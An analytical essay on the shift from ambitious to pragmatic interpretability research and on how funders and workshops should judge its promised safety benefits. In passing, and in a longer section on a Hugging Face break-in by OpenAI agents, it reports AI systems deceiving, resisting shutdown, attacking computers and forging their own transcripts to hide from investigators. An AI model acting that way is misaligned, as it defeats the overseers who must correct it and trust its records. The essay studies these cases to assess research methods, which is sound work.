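On 1 December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call their new approach "pragmatic interpretability". They now choose problems that they think must be solved for AI as capable as people to turn out well, and judge their progress by measurable tasks.

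One reason was the team's disappointment with the ambitious work, both its own and other people's. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks often compensate for parts that researchers remove, which makes ablation misleading. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, use tools and work over many turns, so the whole algorithm is far more complicated than a single pass through the network. The team concedes that more time and money might overcome these obstacles, and does not say everyone should stop trying.

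The other main reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now cheat, deceive and recognise when they are being tested, so researchers can study current versions of the problems they expect in future models. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that highly capable AI arrives within two to five years.

Much of the argument comes from the team's experience in 2024, when it spent most of the year on sparse autoencoders. The researchers reduced reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered, or how small it had to be before a dictionary became useful. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more from the detection experiments that led it to give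 sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

The team now tries to start each project from a "North Star", an intermediate goal such as identifying hidden aims in future models. Nobody can test that directly, so the team picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models. For hidden aims, the proxy task is for blinded investigators to find an aim that someone has planted in a model. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting and reading the model's reasoning, and develops something more complicated only if those fail.

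In a project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from flawed training data. They set themselves a task in which every training example contained a misleading cue and they could not change the data. Several ideas failed, but removing the activation directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning worked. This method could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

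In another project, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model learns when its developers train it to reason at length. They compared the trained model's predictions with the original's, token by token, and found that the large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. Given the word "Wait", the original model could reconsider fairly well by itself, which suggested that training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider rather than how. To test this, they let the original model write the text and used the trained one only to signal, through a steering vector, when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

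That is a good experiment by the standards of Lakatos and Worrall. The hypothesis came from one observation and predicted the result of another, and the hybrid could easily have done no better than the original model. Pragmatic work can therefore produce new scientific facts, although this one does not identify the features or circuits responsible.

The approach has its own weaknesses. Nanda, Engels and colleagues warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a proxy task by catching only models that admit to lying, and then miss real deception. They also allow researchers to explore freely for about two weeks and then choose a task to validate what they found. Success on a task chosen afterwards is weaker evidence, because a researcher can look for one that suits the finding, so readers would need to know how many tasks the researcher considered.

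The team's leading example, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't follow the team's preferred procedure either. In that audit, Anthropic steered the model away from its awareness of being tested. According to the DeepMind post, the work began with curiosity about what would happen, and Lindsey, who led it, finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check. The post also gives the model's rate of misbehaviour as roughly 8%, which was close to the worst result from 14 steering directions. The example supports the claim that incomplete understanding can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that researchers should start with a proxy task.

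DeepMind's advice also has a scientific drawback, because a field that followed it would do less of the work that has been most progressive by Lakatos's test. The team holds work on toy models to a higher standard because the findings may not carry over to large ones. This is reasonable for safety, but researchers have made their best series of confirmed predictions about small networks that do modular arithmetic and group multiplication.

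### Gao's defence of ambition

Leo Gao, who has worked on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without defining it exactly. AI developers, for example, have no agreed definition of general intelligence, yet their models' test scores have improved.

Gao proposes measuring feature quality by writing an explanation of when each feature activates, predicting its activations from the explanation alone, and replacing the real values in the model with the predictions. If the model still works, the explanations have captured what matters. He also wants tests of whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain.

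Researchers have since made progress on measures like these. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar substitution test on neurons, and Arora and colleagues found small, nearly complete circuits for verb agreement. Gao was right that the measures were usable and left room for improvement.

DeepMind's researchers could reply that reconstruction error was also a usable measure with room to improve, and that they lost months working on it. Gao's substitution test is better because it fails unless the explanations predict something, whereas a dictionary can reconstruct activations without anyone understanding it. But the test shares reconstruction error's other weakness, since nobody knows how accurate the simulated values must be before the explanations are good enough to find a hidden aim.

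The dispute is about what the measures are for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want to judge ambitious research also by its results on practical tasks. This is right for a funder interested in safety but too narrow as a test of the science, since the discovery of Neptune would not have counted as progress by that standard. Gao's measures can show that explanations are becoming more accurate, but showing that the accuracy is useful requires tests against other methods.

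### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team had the best-known ambitious agenda, which Lindsey describes in the update of 3 December 2026 as long-term research aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, the team had moved much of its effort to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

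Lindsey attributes the shift mainly to a growing need for the work. Newer Claude models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies need to find out why and explain it to the public. The new priorities also fit Amodei's goal for 2027 better than a plan to understand everything first would.

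This is weaker evidence against the ambitious programme than DeepMind's announcement, where the team gave disappointment as a reason. A company with urgent incidents to investigate might move its researchers even if their long-term work were going well. The two announcements are also not independent, since the teams read each other's work and DeepMind's main example was an Anthropic audit. However, the encouraging neuron results of autumn 2026 came out before Lindsey's update and did not reverse the shift.

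### Were the returns "roughly nonexistent"?

In May 2025, before either announcement, Hendrycks and Hiscott judged that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Their assessment was harsh but close to right about safety benefits. Anthropic's first auditing game had gone well, but three months later even Potts, a defender of the field, had no success story from a commercial model. They were wrong about the science, because researchers had by then confirmed new predictions about induction heads and group multiplication.

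The verdict on safety does not hold if interpretability includes every method that uses a model's internals. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is the clearest counterexample. Natural language autoencoders, probes used as monitors, and Shone and Dunlap's checks on unlearning have also shown some practical value.

Much less has changed under the narrow definition. The best case is probably Anthropic's study of calm and destructive commands in Mythos Preview. Sparse autoencoders contributed to the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but simply contrasting prompts worked about as well there, and the autoencoders helped little on *AuditBench*.

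The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful check because neither company chose it as a demonstration. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, examines the evidence available to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out having missed better ones.

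Reading activations should help most with a model that edits its own records. Yet Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI believes its current monitor, which reads written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

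Henry concludes that nobody examined the model's internals, but not that the tools would have failed. This is fair, since apparently nobody tried them. The incident does show that, more than a year after the verdict of "roughly nonexistent", interpretability had no reported part in an investigation where its advocates would most want it.

### Two readings of the changes

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog post by an outside observer, describes researchers as having given up on finding one true technique, even if that technique was "actually understanding things", and the field as starting to feel exciting again. Critics can take this change to mean that the programme has abandoned its hard core and kept the name, while supporters can conclude that it has learned which problems it can solve.

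DeepMind's own statements support the critics. The team says that its new work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter. But the name matters when judging the record, because a team that uses whichever method works will have successes whatever networks are like inside. If those successes all count in favour of mechanistic interpretability, no result can count against it. DeepMind's researchers did good work when they explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by rewording a prompt, but that work didn't support the claim that networks contain circuits.

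DeepMind's team has given up the plan to map circuits nearly completely, but it has not denied that they exist and still works with directions for concepts. In Laudan's terms, the team has stopped pursuing the programme but still accepts its basic claims. This describes the change better than Lakatos's account, which would treat it as rejecting the programme.

Some evidence also supports the supporters' reading. In another project DeepMind supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders to study why models hallucinate. Without setting out to find them, they came across features that seemed to respond only to people and things the model could recall facts about, and others that seemed to respond only to unfamiliar ones. Steering with these features made the model give false answers to questions it would otherwise have declined, or claim ignorance of simple facts. This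 fits the team's conclusion that dictionaries are good for discovery and that a purpose-built dataset is better once researchers know what to study.

Some people also still back the older goal. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. A chief executive's interest makes the hard core less likely to disappear for lack of money, though it isn't evidence that the theory is true.

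So far, the critics' reading better fits what DeepMind's team now works on. Anthropic is a mixed case because it continues basic research and its fellowship programme supported the neuron studies. The lesson that supporters say the field has learned is largely about when not to use its most elaborate tools.

Results over the next few years should distinguish between the readings better than the announcements do. If the programme has lost its hard core and kept only its name, interpretability teams will report more successes, but these will come from probes, written descriptions of activations and directions made from pairs of prompts. Companies will gradually drop attribution graphs and feature dictionaries from their safety assessments. Anyone who repeats a successful audit without any knowledge of the mechanism will get about as good a result. Researchers will also have to investigate each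 new model afresh, because they will have no theory of its parts to carry over from the last one.

If researchers in the programme have learned which problems it can solve, they should be able to name those problems in advance. The obvious candidates are audits of models that behave well under test and write nothing suspicious. In blinded audits that mix such models with innocent ones, tools based on features, neurons or circuits should beat both simple probes and methods that read only text. Knowledge of mechanisms should also save work. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses neurons' existing functions, so auditors should be able to label a model's neurons once and use those labels to find what later training has changed. This should work on models trained on broad, varied data, not only on those where narrow training has left strong artificial traces.

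On both readings, probes should become more valuable as models write out less of their reasoning, so success with probes won't show which reading is right. A better test would have two equally skilled teams audit the same model for the same concealed behaviour, one having studied the model's mechanisms and the other having only its activations and simple classifiers.

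## How funders and publication venues should weigh promised benefits

Funders have to decide whether to support interpretability research before anyone has tested what it is good for. They therefore pay partly for its promissory value, the value of benefits that researchers expect but have not yet delivered. Editors and conference organisers face a milder version of this problem when, for example, a paper justifies studying how models do arithmetic by suggesting that the work may one day help detect deception.

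### Who pays and who publishes

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, invited proposals for a pilot programme in interpretability, due by 26 May 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer models away from it. Schmidt Sciences may invest much more if the pilot finds "signs of meaningful progress". Its broader programme on trustworthy AI had one tier of grants up to $1 million and another of $1 million to $5 million. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a blinded competition in which teams must find deceptive behaviour that they don't know about in advance.

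Some governments and companies employ researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, ran the auditing game on models that hid their abilities. The company teams behind well-known results can be small. In December 2025, DeepMind's researchers estimated that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, had five people.

Private investors have put in far larger sums. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports a $50 million round less than a year after the company's founding, with Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports a second round, which raised $150 million from investors including Eric Schmidt and valued the company at $1.25 billion. That round would pay for 150 of the largest grants in the interpretability pilot. But investors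 make money if customers buy Goodfire's software, whether or not it makes AI safer, so the valuation is weak evidence about how likely the safety benefits are.

Conferences are short of space and reviewers. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop drew more than 600 people in 2025. They planned the 2026 edition to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) report in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* that submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The conference hall had room for about 200 posters.

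Part of the growth probably comes from AI tools that make papers easier to produce. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop's programme, sometimes read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. They ran every paper and review through a program that detects AI-written text, and it flagged 17% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-written. For 24 papers that read as heavily AI-written and had both AI-written and human reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. The program assesses only writing style, so a flagged paper may still report sound research. Even so, a workshop in this position can't rely on a rule that takes an expert several hours per paper to enforce.

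### How promises attract money and then bind people

Sociologists have studied how such promises work in other technologies. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, observe that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and investors have to keep paying. Their example is clinical biotechnology, including gene therapies. Van Lente and Rip (1998) described how promises turn into requirements: once enough people accept that a technology will do something, its developers have to organise their work around doing it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) presented this research as a field of its own.

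Interpretability researchers said that looking inside models might expose deception. Schmidt Sciences now calls the research "uniquely promising" for that purpose, and its pilot excludes interpretability work that has no clear application to deceptive behaviour. Someone who wants to study how models do arithmetic must look for money elsewhere or add a promise about deception to the proposal. If enough researchers add one, the field will seem to the next funder to agree about what it will deliver, even though many made the promise only to qualify for funding.

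The promises may still be true. A shared expectation can help bring about what it predicts by attracting the people and computers that the work needs. Being bound by a promise can also be useful. Anthropic had set a public deadline for its goal on alignment assessments, so outsiders could see that it retired the goal after the deadline had passed. If it had promised only to keep improving its methods, they would have had no specific goal or deadline to check it against.

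### Lakatos's advice to editors and foundations

In 1971, Lakatos wrote that scientists who stay with a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private. He said editors should refuse their papers, which he expected either to restate the old position solemnly or to explain away the counterevidence by changing the wording, and research foundations "should refuse money". He added in a footnote that such decisions would be controversial and need common sense, and that scientists must be able to appeal.

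Lakatos's 1971 advice to funders is hard to reconcile with his wish to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals. It is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Feyerabend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feyerabend objected that funders who cut off every degenerating programme would end some that could have recovered. Lakatos replied that philosophers should appraise programmes and not tell scientists or funders what to do.

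In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme that attributed IQ differences between groups to environment was degenerating compared with its rival, which attributed them to heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity could not explain. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's verdict would have withdrawn its money from the programme that later took the lead.

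A funder can avoid much of this conflict by refusing money to one line of work within a programme. Schmidt Sciences, for example, excludes research on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders unless it measures an effect on monitoring or steering. This leaves the programme's hard core alone and ends funding for one kind of repair to the protective belt, which DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on. Researchers who think a better objective would help can still propose to measure whether it does.

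Leniency also makes more sense in judging the research than in deciding whether to use its methods. A young theory may deserve leniency because its rivals have had longer to develop, but a company choosing a monitor for this year's models has no reason to favour a method for being new. A grant supports what Laudan calls the pursuit of a theory rather than its acceptance.

### Paying in stages

A funder who can't tell which projects will succeed can pay for a first stage and then decide whether to continue. In this invented example, a project has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 100, and each of three stages costs 4. Funding all three stages of every project gives an average result of

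0.1 × 100 − 3 × 4 = −2

Now suppose the funder tests each project after the first stage and continues only those that pass. The pass rate is 80% for projects that would succeed and 20% for the others. Out of 1,000 projects, 100 would succeed, and 80 of those pass. Of the other 900, 180 pass. The funder pays 4 for each of the 1,000 first stages and 8 for the remaining stages of each of the 260 projects that continue, a total of 6,080. The 80 successes are worth 8,000. The gain is 1,920, or 1.92 per project, even though the funder has stopped 20 projects that would have succeeded.

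The general formula, where s is the share of good projects that pass and f is the share of the others that pass, is

average result = 10s − 4 − 8 (0.1s + 0.9f)

The gain disappears quickly as the test gets worse at telling good projects from bad ones.

| Test after stage one | Good projects that pass | Others that pass | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so every project continues | 100% | 100% | −2.00 |
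| Discriminating test | 80% | 20% | +1.92 |
| Weaker test | 60% | 40% | −1.36 |
| Test that nearly everyone passes | 99% | 95% | −1.73 |
| Test that most good projects fail | 30% | 20% | −2.68 |

A hand-picked demonstration of steering is probably close to the fourth row, since anyone with a dictionary of millions of features can find a few with striking effects. A blinded audit that includes innocent models should discriminate better, but it costs more. In this example, the test is worth funding at up to 1.92 per project, almost half the cost of a stage.

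There must also be a real possibility that the funder will stop the project after the test. Once the funder has paid for the first stage, the other two cost 8 and bring in 10 on average, so continuing looks like a gain of 2 even if nobody has learned anything. A funder who skips the test will therefore have good reason to finish the project, even if it was not worth funding in the first place.

### The dispute over undirected research

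Defenders of basic science fear what the last row of the table describes. When DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the team's emphasis on work that brings benefits within ten years and on theories of change, which explain how a piece of work will lead to the desired result. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world.

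If Ngo is right, the best projects will fail a test tied to a practical task as often as the worst. His objection matters even if the test is fairly good, because breakthroughs may be worth far more than ordinary successes. If success in the example is worth 1,000 instead of 100, funding everything gains 88 per project, while using the discriminating test gains about 74. Out of every 1,000 projects, the test stops 20 good ones, which are now worth more than the money it saves. If success is worth more than 296, the break-even value, the funder should continue even with projects that fail the test.

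But anyone can claim that a project might be worth 1,000. DeepMind's researchers granted that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries and said that some of the field should do it, though they disagreed among themselves about how much. They argued that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They described a choice between exploring new ideas and exploiting known ones, and said the difficulty is recognising which ideas deserve persistence. They usually allow two weeks for exploration and recommend extending it at most once if it produces no useful test. They allow more time for research with slower experiments, and a researcher whose approach fails can try another approach to the same problem.

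Two weeks sounds far too short for basic science. The work on modular addition and group multiplication ran from 2023 to 2026, and nobody could have justified it by a safety task during that time. However, DeepMind's team also accepts a much simpler test for research that aims at understanding, in which the researcher uses the hypothesis to predict what an intervention will do and then checks the prediction. The group-multiplication studies would have passed that test several times. They would have had more trouble meeting the team's other condition, that the understanding should matter for safety, and its higher standard for toy models.

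The disagreement is more about which test to use for basic research than about whether to test it. Funders can ask for predictions whether or not they accept Ngo's view that demanding a theory of change steers people away from important science. The two are compatible because Newton and Darwin said what observers should find, even though they could not have foreseen the practical consequences of their theories.

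A critic of the pragmatic approach predicts that people will gradually stop judging interpretability by how much it helps them understand models, and will judge it by improvement on a chosen metric, because that is easier to see. Researchers would then have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing against methods that don't require it. The critic's example is the natural language autoencoder, which may help an auditor without explaining anything, because it doesn't show which part of an activation led to which words.

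Schmidt Sciences' pilot gives this worry some support, since it excludes studies of how models generalise unless the studies also assess deceptive behaviour. Such exclusions are reasonable for one programme with one aim, but if every funder adopted them, researchers running the kinds of experiments with the best record of confirmed predictions would have nowhere to apply for funding. The organisers of the Actionable Interpretability Workshop asked for ways to measure practical impact and also invited arguments that it should not be a goal.

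### Did interpretability take resources from better safety work?

Dan Hendrycks, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety, responded to DeepMind's announcement by saying the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He blamed the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah. If he is right, the benefits of interpretability have to be weighed against whatever its researchers would otherwise have done for safety.

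How much interpretability funding takes away from other safety research depends on who provides it. Goodfire's investors would probably have put their $200 million into other start-ups, so little of it came at the expense of other safety research. But when a philanthropic funder has a fixed budget for AI safety, each grant for feature dictionaries leaves less money for better behavioural tests or security.

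Hendrycks's criticism is strongest when applied to researchers' time. DeepMind's team concluded that sparse autoencoders did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them. The same people then turned to other methods and explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown, which they had the skills to do a year earlier. But some of the time spent on interpretability was not wasted, even by Hendrycks's standards. Interpretability researchers ran many of the comparisons that showed how well simple probes work, and Schmidt Sciences now describes trained probes as the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour. Students who joined the field because they found it beautiful might otherwise have gone into AI work unrelated to safety.

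A funder could reasonably have made that decision in 2022 to find out how sparse autoencoders compared with probes, since nobody had yet tested both on a wide range of tasks. The delay before anyone ran those comparisons is much harder to defend. Funders might have had the results a year or two sooner, at little cost, if they had required the comparisons in the first round of grants.

### Which rules would help

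Dated milestones are already common, but they seldom decide whether funding continues. Schmidt Sciences requires a timeline from applicants and interim reports from grantees, but describes its meetings with grantees as "not evaluative". This is reasonable, because people are more open about failures when their next payment doesn't depend on the conversation. Schmidt Sciences will consider a larger investment after the pilot, but its call for proposals doesn't specify how much progress would be enough.

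A useful milestone specifies a result, a rival method and a date. A team might write, "By June 2028, on ten models with hidden aims and ten without, our tool will find at least six of the hidden aims, flag at most one model without them, and beat auditors who use only text." The team should also give a probability, as Casper did for Anthropic's paper in 2024. A team that honestly gives 30% may still deserve the grant, and if funders penalise low probabilities, teams will inflate them.

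Compulsory baselines are also in use. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights, and hopes for steering methods that outperform prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Requiring baselines is probably the easiest rule to adopt, since prompting a model takes minutes and a linear probe needs little computing power. But researchers may choose a baseline that is easy to beat, or set it up badly. Sparse autoencoders looked better than neurons for years partly because earlier studies had measured the neurons in the wrong place. The funder, or a reviewer who works on the rival method, should therefore choose the baseline. For a study of how a network works, the baseline should be another explanation, as when researchers compared the matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication.

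Preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and plan before the experiment, is rarer. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it and argues that they should. A workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference did review plans before any results existed, according to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026). That study also set a minimum effect size in advance and shelved any idea that fell short of it.

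*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, provides an example of a full record of predictions. The researchers saved each prediction in a time-stamped file before the relevant data existed or before they had read them, and released the file with the paper. They listed every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and never moved one out of the last group. For each of seven groups of predictions, they also named in advance a result that would refute the underlying idea, and that result occurred in two groups. Readers learn far more from this record than they would from a paper that reported only the other five groups.

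Interpretability researchers often can't preregister their first look at a network, because they don't yet have a hypothesis. They could explore one model freely and then register what they expect to find in another. Registration is also easier to abuse here than in medicine, where a trial takes years and leaves records in hospitals. A researcher can run an experiment on a small network, register the result as a prediction and repeat the experiment, all in one day. One remedy is to register predictions about a model that its developer hasn't released yet. New models with public weights come out often enough that researchers wouldn't have to wait long.

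Venues have done the most to encourage negative results and outside replication. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, announced a special track for reproducing well-known interpretability results. It encouraged controls, such as networks with random weights, and tests on new models and datasets. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* made an existing reproducibility challenge an official track of the 2026 conference, and it welcomes failures to reproduce results as well as confirmations. Among funders, Schmidt Sciences is interested in results showing that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

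The NeurIPS track covers claims published at leading conferences and journals since 2025. Anthropic published its attribution graphs and many of its other main results on its own website, so a careful failure to reproduce them might not qualify, even though few results in the field have had more influence. Outsiders also can't repeat experiments on commercial models without the weights, but a venue can ask the company to repeat them on a public model or to let an outside team run them under supervision.

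*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes continuing review after publication on a shared platform where researchers would record critiques and negative results. It gives the example of two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour and a third that later found both partly right. A reader who finds only the first paper today has no easy way to learn about the other two. Reviewers would be hard to find, since workshops already struggle to get each paper read once.

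Software could take over some of that work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI system that runs the code behind a study and checks whether the results support the written claims. In 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, the system found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. For a workshop with 801 submissions, this is much more practical than asking volunteers to rerun experiments. These checks don't show whether a result holds for another model or matters for safety, so they can only supplement replication.

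Funders and publication venues should review scientific merit and safety claims separately, though none seems to have fully adopted this rule. Schmidt Sciences has made a start by listing scientific quality and potential impact as different criteria, but the same reviewers may judge both. Suppose reviewers score one proposal 9 for science and 3 for safety, and another 6 for each. Both average 6, but the first is a good choice for a science foundation and a poor one for a funder who wants safer models this decade.

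Under separate review, interpretability specialists would judge whether a project's predictions are new and whether its experiments could contradict them. People whose job is to test or monitor models, and who don't care whether an answer comes from a circuit or a text classifier, would judge the safety claim. They would ask which task the work should improve, by how much, and over which existing method. Each group would report its own score, and the funder would decide which one matters for the grant.

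A workshop could not find two sets of reviewers for every submission, so it could send a paper for safety review only if the abstract claims a safety benefit. Authors could avoid that review by deleting the claim. Many probably would, and a good paper about how a network multiplies permutations would be no worse without it.
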